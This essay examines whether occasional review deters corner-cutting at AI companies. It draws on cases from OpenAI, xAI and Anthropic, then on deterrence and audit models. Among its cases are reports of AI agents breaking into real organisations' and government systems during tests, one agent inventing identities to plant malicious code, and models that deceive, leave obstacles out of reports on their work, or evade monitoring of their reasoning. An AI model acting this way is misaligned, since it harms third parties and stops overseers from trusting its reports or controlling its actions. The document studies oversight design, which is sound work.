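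The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide on deployment measured it.

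OpenAI launched because the numbers were favourable, despite a few people's misgivings. It later described this decision as the wrong call.

The prospect of a later review might not have changed this choice. A manager who expects to justify a decision six months later may feel safer with the option that has the better test results. Testers' bad feelings about a model are a weak defence for delaying a product, and would have been a weaker one if the model had turned out to be fine. Expecting a review could therefore lead people to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to document. To avoid this, a review body would have to make clear beforehand that it will ask how a team dealt with its testers' doubts.

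The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward in training. OpenAI thought the changes together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A review body that sampled individual changes could have approved every one and still missed the problem.

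After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and tendency to deceive, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on qualitative signals, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected little to change. A team at OpenAI could now predict that reviewers would ask about sycophancy, which it had much less reason to expect before April 2025.

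### Three changes to Grok in 2025

In the GPT‑4o case, people followed the review. xAI says that people there twice changed Grok's system prompt without the required agreement or review.

A change to Grok's instructions in February 2025 directed it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the change by asking Grok about its instructions, and xAI reversed it. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without confirmation and described it as a well-meant mistake.

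On 14 May, someone changed the prompt so that Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review of prompt changes. The company does not appear to have named the person or announced a penalty.

After the embarrassment in February, anyone at xAI with access to the prompt should have known that unauthorised edits could become international news. The prospect of exposure evidently did not deter at least one person from making the edit in May, perhaps because that person expected the company to get the blame. The same publicity may have deterred other employees, but there would be no public record of edits they chose not to make.

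xAI then announced three further controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts is the most interesting of these for a small review body. It lets thousands of outsiders look at each change, at almost no cost to the company, and an employee can be fairly sure that somebody will read hers.

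In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The update was live for about 16 hours and included outdated instructions, such as not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The company did not claim that anyone had evaded its review this time, and there is no evidence of displacement, but a reviewer who read only the published prompts could have missed these instructions.

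The published prompt also had a similar line, which xAI added in early July, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Some outsiders read this instruction before the incident, and xAI removed it after the posts. Publication makes unauthorised changes easier to notice, but it does little about a change that the company's leaders want, unless outsiders can persuade them to reverse it.

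### Test environments with real consequences

Several of AI companies' most serious configuration failures of 2026 happened during tests, which deployment rules covered poorly. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest break-in happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency, so for roughly three months the public had no warning that such tests could reach real targets.

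Other incidents also took time to surface. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on healthcare gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics service on 18 June, and then to three more government systems after running into obstacles. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which cites Live Science. The Medicare service held aggregate statistics, separate from records of individual claims.

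Outside evaluators make configuration errors too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In the most serious case, according to UA.News, an agent tried to insert malicious code into open-source software and invented identities to win over its maintainer. The institute judged that it had set up some tasks so that the goal was difficult or impossible to reach, and that some agents responded by looking for ways around the intended limits. A review body that runs its own tests may therefore need someone to check them.

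Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have described a review body that examined the settings of these tests beforehand. An engineer preparing a test would have had little reason to expect a committee to ask about the network rules. Most of these failures also look like mistakes, and the prospect of review can't deter people from an error they don't know they are making. It could still help indirectly, if an engineer who expects questions about isolation rechecks the connection before starting. How much this would help depends on whether she has the skill and time to find the fault.

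The companies have mostly responded with rules and technical controls, such as OpenAI's ban on live internet access in frontier training. Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report that draws on Axios. These measures seem better suited to the problem than occasional review. The lawyer Everett Lupton, cited by UA.News, thinks companies need access restrictions, detailed logs and automatic shutdown because an agent can make more decisions in a short time than a person can follow.

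If the default is no internet access, a review body could concentrate on requests for exceptions. Every request creates a record with a name and a reason, and the body can sample those requests. There are far fewer of them than there are test settings, so even a few reviewers could examine a meaningful share.

### Reviews that delayed or stopped a decision

OpenAI has also recently stopped work until it met a standard. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks and kept some larger reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote that month that a significant number of smaller workloads remained paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the new security standard.

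For GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A team that knows about this test has a reason to fix problems before reaching it. But the team knows this review will happen, so its behavior here is little evidence of how it would treat a change with a 1% chance of review.

The best-known refusal came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to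 deception than earlier ones.

This is roughly the kind of decision OpenAI had promised to make after the GPT‑4o rollback, since it treated problems with behaviour as reason enough to stop a launch. That promise may have contributed to the delay. But by September OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House event for AI executives the next day. Any company in that position would have had strong reasons to delay a model with these faults, whatever its review procedure.

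It is also unclear whether a review body made the decision. Associated Press attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and Jain runs safety systems. In November, OpenAI cited GPT‑6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards, but it did not credit the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' committee. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". He thinks OpenAI deserves credit for it but objects to a private company deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

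Who made the decision may matter less to staff than the fact that a nearly finished flagship model failed. Teams working on the next version could see that they might lose their release date if alignment results were poor. They could also learn something about the standard from OpenAI's statement, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done.

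OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes in part in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

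The omission of obstacles looks close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. OpenAI may also have judged the remaining fault tolerable with additional safeguards. Either reason could justify the release, but an engineer would find it difficult to infer from the two decisions how much omission is too much. A published threshold, or a short explanation of why one model passed and the other failed, would make the standard much easier to predict.

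Both companies have continued to delay some work since then. Exame reported on 24 November that Anthropic had postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security. Pre-training is the initial phase in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. OpenAI said that its safety requirements might delay releases. Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt, and on 23 November OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation.

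### Employees who raise concerns

Employees reported several of these problems. An employee told McCauley about the test in India, and researchers raised the concerns behind the GPT-6.1 decision. A team is more likely to face review if its colleagues are willing to report problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had written to its directors and safety committees, asking the company to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that their departure was related to their safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which cites CNBC.

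OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals may be true, but the effect on other employees depends on what they believe, and some may now hesitate to write to a committee. A team that expects its colleagues to keep quiet has less to fear from a review body that chooses cases from complaints. OpenAI could reduce this effect by letting someone outside the management chain examine the dismissals.

The outside assessors at OpenAI would not fully solve this problem. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with that employee. McCauley's informant needed no such permission to speak to her after a meeting. Asking OpenAI to attest to what an employee said would also alert the company that someone has talked.

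### How much these cases can establish

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, someone sued or a famous model was not released. Reporters would seldom hear about an engineer who reruns an evaluation in case the safety board asks about it, and they would have no reason to write about her. Counting the failures and successes above would therefore give a poor estimate of how often review works. The UK institute's figure of 10 runs out of 122 has a known denominator, but it measures how agents behaved in demanding cybersecurity trials, so it is weak evidence of how often staff make bad configuration decisions.

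Many of the witnesses have an interest in the outcome. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Toner and McCauley were among the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. Zilis works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Fortune (2025) reported that Campbell was one of 12 former employees who filed a brief in Musk's case. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also have an interest in how their own mistakes are described, and each chose what to disclose about the causes.

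Some of the testimony goes against what these interests would predict, which makes it more credible. Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify his removal. According to SarkariForms, Campbell said xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Todor Markov, who joined the same brief as Campbell, told Fortune that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

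Second-hand reports have also introduced errors. SarkariForms reports that McCauley testified that Altman claimed an exemption for GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. This appears to merge two episodes, because Microsoft ran the Indian test in 2022 and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Bloomberg Government reports that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives, but Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony better. These discrepancies don't undermine the central claim about the exemption, but details that appear in only one report deserve caution.

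Even a complete and accurate record would leave the deterrent effect uncertain, because it would not show what the same people would have done without a review body. Without the safety board, Murati might have asked for the same tests, and Microsoft might have run a larger trial in India, or several trials.

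## When theory predicts that possible review will change decisions

A formal model can be used to compare the same team with and without a review body, which the cases from OpenAI and xAI don't allow, but the modeler has to assume how the team decides. Economists and political scientists have built such models for tax cheats, speeding drivers and trial judges, so applying them to prompt edits is an analogy. They are still useful for working out how many reviews a company would need and which assumptions the answer depends on.

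### When cutting a corner pays

The usual starting point is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker, an economist, assumed that a person commits an offence if she expects to benefit more from it than from spending her time on something else. If p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment and Y the income from the offence, her expected utility from offending is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U converts income into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, this simplifies to Y − pf.

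A review body needs one more term, because a reviewer can examine a change and miss its fault. Let p now be the review rate, d the chance that a review finds the fault, S the cost of an adverse finding to the team, and g the team's gain from cutting the corner. A risk-neutral team will do the work properly when

p × d × S > g.

Suppose a company makes 2,000 configuration changes a quarter, each by a different team, and its review body has time for 20 reviews. A team can save three days by skipping part of the evaluations. A review has an 80% chance of revealing this, and the body then holds up the team's next release for 30 days. (All these numbers are hypothetical.)

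If the body picks its 20 cases at random, p is 1% and the expected loss from skipping the tests is 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.24 days, or about two hours of working time. Skipping them saves three days, so every team still does so despite the possibility of review.

The company could try to fix this by changing any one of the four terms.

| Term | Now | What it would take to stop the skipping |
|---|---|---|
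| Review rate (p) | 1%, or 20 reviews | More than 12.5%, or over 250 reviews |
| Chance of finding the fault (d) | 80% | Impossible, since even 100% gives only 0.3 days |
| Delay after an adverse finding (S) | 30 days | More than 375 days |
| Time saved by skipping the tests (g) | 3 days | Less than 0.24 days |

Better reviewers would therefore barely affect deterrence at this review rate, though they would still correct more of the changes they examined. The last row may be the most practical. If engineers could automate the tests so that running them took an hour, even a 1% chance of review would be enough.

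Threatening a harsher penalty takes less effort than conducting a review. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral and punishment causes society some loss, the authorities minimize losses by making conviction very rare and punishment very harsh. He thought this might help explain why English-speaking countries punished convicts so severely in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few offenders. But a company is unlikely to delay a product for more than a year because a team saved three days. If staff don't believe managers would impose the penalty, S is effectively much lower than the written rule suggests.

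Deterrence depends on how likely staff think a review is. The psychologist Tom Tyler likewise describes rule-related behaviour in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) as a response to people's perceived likelihood of being caught and punished. A body with a 1% review rate could deter teams for a while if they thought the rate was 15%, although they would probably notice after a few quarters with few reviews. Raising the rate to 15% without telling anybody would also be a mistake, because "an unperceived threat has no deterrent power", as the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman put it in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005).

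### Concentrating the reviews

Now suppose the body announces that it will draw all 20 reviews from one class of 150 high-risk changes, such as those that give a model a new tool or access to the internet. The review rate in that class is 13.3%, and the expected loss from skipping the tests is 3.2 days, slightly more than the three days saved. The other 1,850 teams know that nobody will review them, but they were skipping the tests anyway, so the company loses no deterrence there in this example.

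The class has little room to grow, because deterrence fails above about 160 changes. If proper tests for a network change take four days, the class has to be smaller than 120.

Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, make the same argument about tax returns. In their example, a false deduction is worth $100 and the penalty is $1,000. If the tax office has enough staff to audit 6% of all taxpayers, the expected penalty is $60, so everybody cheats. If it instead announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, it can audit 12% of them. Their expected penalty rises to $120, so they all stop cheating. Both halves are equally prone to cheating, so the gain comes entirely from concentrating the audits. A company that focused review on its most dangerous changes should do better still.

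Lando and Shavell find that each inspector normally does the most good at a particular review rate. If the authority lacks the resources to reach this rate everywhere, it should apply that rate to as large a group as it can and review no one else.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, give an example with 100 citizens, half of whom would commit a crime unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check only 50. If they check at random, all 50 tempted citizens offend. If they instead check everyone with brown eyes, a trait unrelated to criminality, only the tempted citizens with blue eyes offend, so crime falls by half. They also prove that police trying to minimise crime never need more than two levels of checking, whatever the distribution of temptation. This is convenient for a review body, since staff can easily remember two rates.

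Both examples depend on how much time each team would save by skipping the tests, and a different distribution of savings can reverse the result. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 teams would save only a tenth of a day, and the other 800 would save three days. Random review at 1% deters the 1,200, because their expected loss of 0.24 days is more than they would gain. If the body moves all its reviews to a class of 150 teams, it deters only those 150, and the number of teams skipping the tests rises from 800 to 1,850.

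A mixture of the two policies does slightly better than either alone. Twelve reviews in a class of 95 changes would give a review rate of 12.6%, enough to deter every team in the class from skipping the tests. The other eight reviews would give the remaining 1,905 changes a rate of 0.42%, enough to deter only the teams with little to gain. If the class contained the usual proportion of each type of team, 762 teams would still skip the tests. The best policy depends on how much each team would save by skipping a proper test, which the company would have to find out.

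Lando and Shavell attach three conditions to their argument:

- **Publicity.** The people in the group must know that they face more checks. If the authority concentrates secretly, they will assume the average rate.
- **Escape.** It must be hard to leave the group. In the example above, a team that can spend a day disguising a network change as a prompt edit will do so, because that costs less than three days of tests. This is displacement, and it pays whenever the disguise is cheaper than compliance.
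- **Scarcity.** The authority must be unable to hire more inspectors at a constant cost each. If it can, then whatever rate is worth paying for in one group is worth paying for in every identical group, and concentration has no advantage.

The scarcity condition is doubtful for a large AI company over more than a year or two. A company that can afford 20 reviews a quarter could probably pay for 250, so its review body may be small more because the company wants little review than because it couldn't get more. But reviewers need training, and engineers who understand the safeguards well enough to review them are also in demand elsewhere in the company.

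A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022), an American think tank, reports that random audits beat predictable ones when inspectors' time is costly and people can hide what they do. A review body can publicize its reviews and still keep this advantage if it announces the class of changes and the rate of review, but not which changes it will pick. A team then knows it has roughly a one in eight chance of review, but can't tidy up only the changes that will be examined.

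A company that reviews changes at two different rates could also estimate how much review deters faults. Eeckhout and colleagues divide the difference in offending between two groups by the difference in their checking rates. For example, if otherwise identical changes had a fault rate of 10% with no review and 4% at a review rate of 13.3%, each additional percentage point of review would prevent about 0.45 percentage points of faults. High-risk changes differ from the rest, so the company would need comparable groups at each rate. It would also need separate assessors to grade the changes.

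### Complaints and the two stable outcomes

In many settings, detecting a breach takes far fewer resources than dealing with it. Eeckhout and colleagues adapted their model for the Belgian police, who could photograph speeding cars at almost no cost but could issue only a limited number of tickets. With this limit, concentrating surveillance is optimal in even more situations, because drivers under heavy surveillance mostly slow down and so use up few tickets.

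A review body that acts on complaints has a similar limit. Suppose that whenever a team skips its tests, a colleague notices and complains, and that nobody ever complains about a team that did the work. The body still has 20 hearings a quarter and picks among the complaints at random. If n teams skip their tests, each of them has a 20/n chance of a hearing (or certainty, if n is 20 or less). Skipping stops paying when

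20/n × 0.8 × 30 > 3, which means n < 160.

If 100 teams skip their tests, each has a 20% chance of a hearing and an expected penalty of 4.8 days. They would do better to run the tests, and as some of them do, the risk to the others grows. If 400 teams skip, each has a 5% chance and an expected penalty of 1.2 days, so more teams skip and the risk falls further. The company ends up with either none or all of its 2,000 teams skipping tests. Both outcomes are stable, and either can occur in the same company with the same 20 hearings and the same penalty.

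Two companies with identical rules could behave very differently if compliance was high at one and low at the other when review began. A review body can stay small and nearly idle if almost everyone complies when it opens. A body of the same size may have no effect if it opens after years of lax practice, but that failure wouldn't show that a small body can never work.

Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished. The average penalty is then $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so they both break it. But suppose the authorities announce that they will punish Al if both offend. Al complies, which means Bob is certain to be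 punished if he breaks the rule, so he complies too and the authorities punish nobody.

In principle, an announced order works for any number of people. A review body could publish a list of teams and hear complaints in that order. The first 20 teams would comply because any complaint against them would certainly be heard. The next 20 would then be in the same position, and so on down the list.

This works only if each team is confident that the teams above it are rational and understand the scheme. Suppose 40 teams near the top skip their tests regardless, perhaps because they don't know the rule. They use up all 20 hearings, so a team at the bottom can skip its tests with no risk of a hearing. If the body drew complaints at random, that team would face a 20 in 41 chance of a hearing, which is more than enough to deter it. So hearing complaints in order seems useful for getting a company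 out of the bad outcome, and a random draw seems useful for keeping it in the good one.

A company could move from one outcome to the other in less delicate ways. If everyone starts out skipping, it could announce that it will hold more than 250 hearings for one quarter, then go back to 20. Or it could keep holding 20 hearings a quarter but reserve them for complaints about 150 teams, adding another 150 teams each quarter once the earlier ones have changed their habits. Covering all 2,000 teams would take 14 quarters, or three and a half years. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, find that concentrating sanctions this way, instead of spreading them evenly, can reduce the punishment needed to tip a group into compliance, especially if warnings come first.

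A review body could also hear the worst complaints first. The lawyers Lemos and Stein (2010) argue that if authorities pursue the most extreme violations, people will avoid being at the extreme, in what they call a "cascaded retreat". This would suit a safety reviewer, who cares most about the worst changes. But for this to work, a team needs some idea of how its conduct compares with other teams', and engineers may know little about what happens outside their own part of the company.

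More capacity usually helps in these models, but not always. *Preventing Crime Waves* (2010) also finds several possible outcomes when enforcement resources are fixed in advance, and it concludes that increasing those resources may make crime worse. It finds that lighter penalties for moderate offences are especially valuable during a crime wave. A review body that imposes a 30-day delay for any fault has a related problem, since a team that has already skipped one test has no further reason to run the others.

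### When complaints are wrong

The calculation assumed perfectly accurate complaints, but some errors matter much more than others. Suppose colleagues report only half of the skipped tests. If 100 teams skip, the body receives 50 complaints and hears 20 of them, so each team still has a 20% chance of a hearing. The limit of 160 teams doesn't change. Missed faults stop review from changing decisions only when colleagues report 12.5% of them or fewer, because then the chance of a hearing is too low even if the body hears every complaint.

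False complaints do more damage because they take up hearings. If colleagues complain about 160 teams that did the work properly, one team that skips its tests competes with them for the 20 hearings. Its chance of a hearing is 20/161, or 12.4%, which is too low to deter it. In a company with 2,000 changes, mistaken complaints about 8% of them would therefore eliminate the good outcome. A body that relied on complaints would need a way to filter them.

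Political scientists have found a related problem in courts. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, someone can tell a higher court that a lower court has departed from the higher court's wishes, but doing so is burdensome. Whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare. A whistleblower can make lower courts more compliant, but past a certain point whistleblowing reduces compliance. The burden is therefore useful because it makes people less likely to raise trivial objections.

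It is hard to know whether an AI company would get too few complaints or too many. There would probably be too few about a reduced safety filter, which almost nobody outside the team may be able to see. But a change to a chatbot's personality could draw too many, because it may annoy thousands of users who have no idea whether anybody skipped a test. Complaints from colleagues who can see the test records are probably closest to what the model requires, provided those colleagues aren't afraid to make them.

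### How courts choose what to audit

A supreme court, too, can hear only a few of the cases that lower courts decide, and it wants lower courts to follow its wishes in the rest. Cameron, Segal and Songer (2000) model this in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*. The higher court can see some facts of a case, the lower court's decision and the lower court's known preferences. The lower court tries to exploit ambiguity in the facts to get the outcome it prefers. In equilibrium, a conservative higher court declines to review conservative decisions, whatever the facts.

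A review body concerned about safety could use the same shortcut and ignore any change that tightens a safeguard. If only 400 of the 2,000 changes loosen one, the same 20 reviews would cover 5% of those changes. That is five times the rate under random review across the company, but still well below 12.5%. The body could raise the rate further by concentrating on teams with a history of pushing for looser settings.

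If the body takes the shortcut of never examining changes that tighten a filter, teams have no reason to fear criticism for blocking too much, and a nervous engineer is always safer blocking more. This would hurt users with legitimate medical or security questions. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the company wants reviews.

Spitzer and Talley (2000), in *Judicial Auditing*, argue that a court may scrutinise a lower decision-maker for imprecision or for bias. A court looking for imprecision tends to review decisions in both directions, while one looking for political bias tends to choose which decisions to review by their direction. A company whose engineers make honest mistakes should therefore sample changes in both directions. If it worries that product teams will trade safety for growth, it has a better argument for reading only the changes that loosen safeguards.

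Spitzer and Talley also suggest that political diversity among the original decision-makers can reduce the resources that review requires. A company might similarly put a safety engineer on each product team, so that some disagreements come up before a change takes effect. This would mean assigning more people to the original decisions and fewer to reviewing them.

The political scientists also disagree about how much power choosing cases confers. Cameron and colleagues emphasise that the system creates incentives for both upper and lower courts, but Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, argues that even a court completely free to choose its cases has only limited power. Talley, in *A Model of Hierarchical Judicial Auditing*, separates "formal" authority from "real" authority, and relates the division between them to the resources review requires, the lower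 court's errors and the ideological difference between the courts. In the example of 2,000 changes, the review body has formal authority over all of them, but the teams have real authority over nearly all of them if they expect no consequences.

These models describe judges, who give written reasons and state the facts in a form that a higher court can read. An engineer who changes a threshold might leave only a one-line note. The review body could misjudge the direction of the change or miss it altogether, and a team that wants to avoid attention can word the note to make either mistake more likely.

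### When effort goes to whatever the reviewer can see

So far the only choice has been whether to run the tests. Real teams also choose how to check a model, and some kinds of checks are easier to review than others. A reviewer can easily examine saved test results a month later, but has much less to go on if someone spent an afternoon talking to the model and noticed that something seemed wrong.

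Suppose a team has ten hours to check a change. Each hour of recorded tests removes 2% of the faults, and each hour of hands-on use removes 4%. At first, the team plans three hours of recorded tests and seven of hands-on use, which would remove 34% of the faults. Then it learns that the review body will judge it by its records, so it switches to eight hours of recorded tests and two of hands-on use, which removes only 24%.

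The reviewer in this example would see a large improvement, because the file contains almost three times as much testing. But the share of faults that reach users has risen from 66% to 76%. The GPT‑4o testers whose doubts OpenAI overrode were doing work similar to the hands-on work in this example.

The harm depends on two assumptions. The first is that the team's time is fixed, so every hour of recorded testing replaces an hour of something else. If the prospect of review leads the team to spend 15 hours in total, it could do the extra tests without giving up the hands-on work. The second is that the hidden work is more valuable. If recorded tests catch more faults than informal use does, the company should want the team to move effort towards them.

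The first assumption is quite realistic close to a release date, and it also applies across teams. If all 150 teams in the high-risk class start running three extra days of tests, that takes 450 working days a quarter, roughly the full-time work of seven engineers. If those engineers previously helped the other 1,850 teams, the unreviewed class could get worse. The simple model of concentration leaves this out because it treats the unreviewed teams as unaffected.

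A reviewer can reduce the distortion by watching the work as it happens, or by rerunning a few checks herself. Both take longer than reading a file, so the body would review fewer changes. In the high-risk class of 150, doing 18 reviews instead of 20 would lower the expected loss of time from 3.2 days to 2.88 and end the deterrent effect.

### When a second look makes the first one worse

Review can also reduce the effort people make in the first place. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, shows this in a model of a civil trial followed by a possible appeal. The trial judge and the appeal court agree completely about what the right outcome would be, so neither is trying to defy the other.

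The judge chooses how much effort to put into the case. More effort makes her more likely to learn something new about its merits, although what she learns may be wrong. She then decides for one side. The loser chooses how much effort to put into an appeal, and more effort makes him more likely to find an error he can show to the higher court. The judge dislikes being reversed because she has to reopen the case and because it is embarrassing.

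Hübert finds that appeals sometimes lead the judge to work less, because the loser's efforts can expose her mistakes. He also finds that a judge who greatly dislikes reversal tends to favour the side with more resources, because that side would mount the stronger appeal. Earlier, more optimistic models assumed either that the two sides were evenly matched or that judges didn't mind reversal. Without either assumption, appeals can increase the number of errors.

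The second result is worrying for a company. A product team whose launch a safety engineer has blocked can bring data, senior managers and a revenue forecast to the review body. The users whom a loose filter might harm probably don't know that there was a decision. If either kind of mistake can lead to an adverse finding but only the product team can present a well-prepared case, a cautious engineer will lean towards the product team, even if she is honest and unbiased.

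The effect on effort depends on when the review happens. Suppose an engineer cares enough about users that she would mind harming them through a fault in her work as much as losing 50 days. A review would catch the fault with probability 0.8 and delay her next release by 30 days. If the review corrects the fault before anyone is harmed, her expected loss from leaving it in is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 days, compared with 50 days without a review. She therefore has less reason to check her own work, because the reviewers will probably catch the fault.

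If a colleague would mind the fault only as much as losing 10 days, the same review raises their expected loss from 10 days to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 days. Review therefore makes less conscientious people more careful and more conscientious people less careful, and which effect is larger depends on whom the company employs.

Complacency is much less of a problem when the body reviews changes that are already live than when it must approve them first. If a fault has already harmed users by the time the body finds it, the conscientious engineer's expected loss is 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 days, so she has more reason to be careful than before. Complacency also matters little when the body reviews a random 1% of changes.

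Hübert also shows that when judges differ in their strengths, assigning them to cases at random can produce more errors than giving them some freedom to choose. A review body would have a similar problem if it sent a specialist in biological weapons to examine network settings. It can still select changes at random and choose who reviews each one.

### Penalties for people with careers

Most of this theory assumes the penalty is a fine, which is the same size whoever pays it and however many others pay too. An engineer is more likely to lose a colleague's respect or a promotion. Hübert cites evidence that trial judges try to avoid reversal even though it costs them no money, so a purely professional penalty can matter, though it isn't fixed like S in the formula.

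The size of the penalty probably depends on how many other people get caught. If adverse findings are rare, colleagues will notice one. If hundreds of teams skip their tests and findings are routine, a finding carries little shame, and managers may accept it as a normal part of business. Suppose the penalty in complaint-led cases is equivalent to only 15 days of delay, instead of 30, once skipping becomes common. The body can then deter skipping only if fewer than 80 teams skip, which makes the bad outcome harder to leave. In the good outcome, a finding would be unusual enough to hurt more than a 30-day delay would.

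The formula also treats each change as a separate gamble by a separate team, but one engineer might make 40 changes in a year. If she skips the tests every time and the body reviews 1% of changes at random, she has a 27% chance of at least one adverse finding by the end of the year. Skipping the tests still looks worthwhile each time if a finding would set her back 30 days, but it may not if a single finding would lose her a promotion. She may also find it easier to make a habit of running the tests than to weigh the odds 40 times.

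Her attitude to risk also matters. Judges commonly believe that the chance of punishment deters offenders more than its severity does, and Becker showed that in his model this implies offenders like risk. For people who dislike risk, severity has the greater effect. Someone with a well-paid job and a reputation to protect plausibly dislikes risk, so rare reviews with serious consequences might influence her more than the risk-neutral calculation suggests.

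Deterrence is also weaker because the 30-day delay falls on the team, and the engineer who skipped the tests may have moved to another team by then. She may also gain much more than three days if an early launch gets her noticed. Kleiman expects swift and predictable punishment to work better than slow and severe punishment, because he thinks people are often impulsive and give too much weight to the immediate future. If an engineer treats a 30-day delay next quarter as if it were 15 days, the review rate needed to change her mind would double from 12.5% to 25%.

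*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), by Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, models a firm that benefits from a reputation for good work and a regulator that can learn the quality of that work only through costly inspections. This seems closer to an engineer's situation than a model based on fines, because she also benefits from a favourable review. A review body that published only its criticisms would give up the incentive that favourable reviews provide.

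Many engineers would run the tests even without a review body, because they think testing is part of the job. For them g is zero or negative, and the formula predicts that review will make no difference. It can't predict whether they would resent being checked or start to see the tests as something they do for the reviewer.

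## Experiments that changed the chance of being audited or reviewed

Researchers can test part of this theory by giving some people a higher chance of review and comparing them with everyone else. Economists have done this with village officials in Indonesia and local governments in Brazil, and found less corruption where officials expected an audit. Many of those officials were stealing, whereas most faults in AI configuration changes are probably honest mistakes. The closest study of honest mistakes, at an American board that hears veterans' appeals, found that random review did not noticeably improve the decisions it covered. Because of its design, the study can't show whether the prospect of review made the judges more careful.

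### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a trial in more than 600 villages in Java that, in 2003, were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its ordinary annual budget. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects, but for the trial they promised to visit every project in 283 randomly chosen villages. Officials there learned of the audit after they had secured the money but before they had bought any materials.

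To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material was in it. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He counted money as missing if a village claimed to have spent more than the road's estimated cost. Some sand always blows off a truck, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

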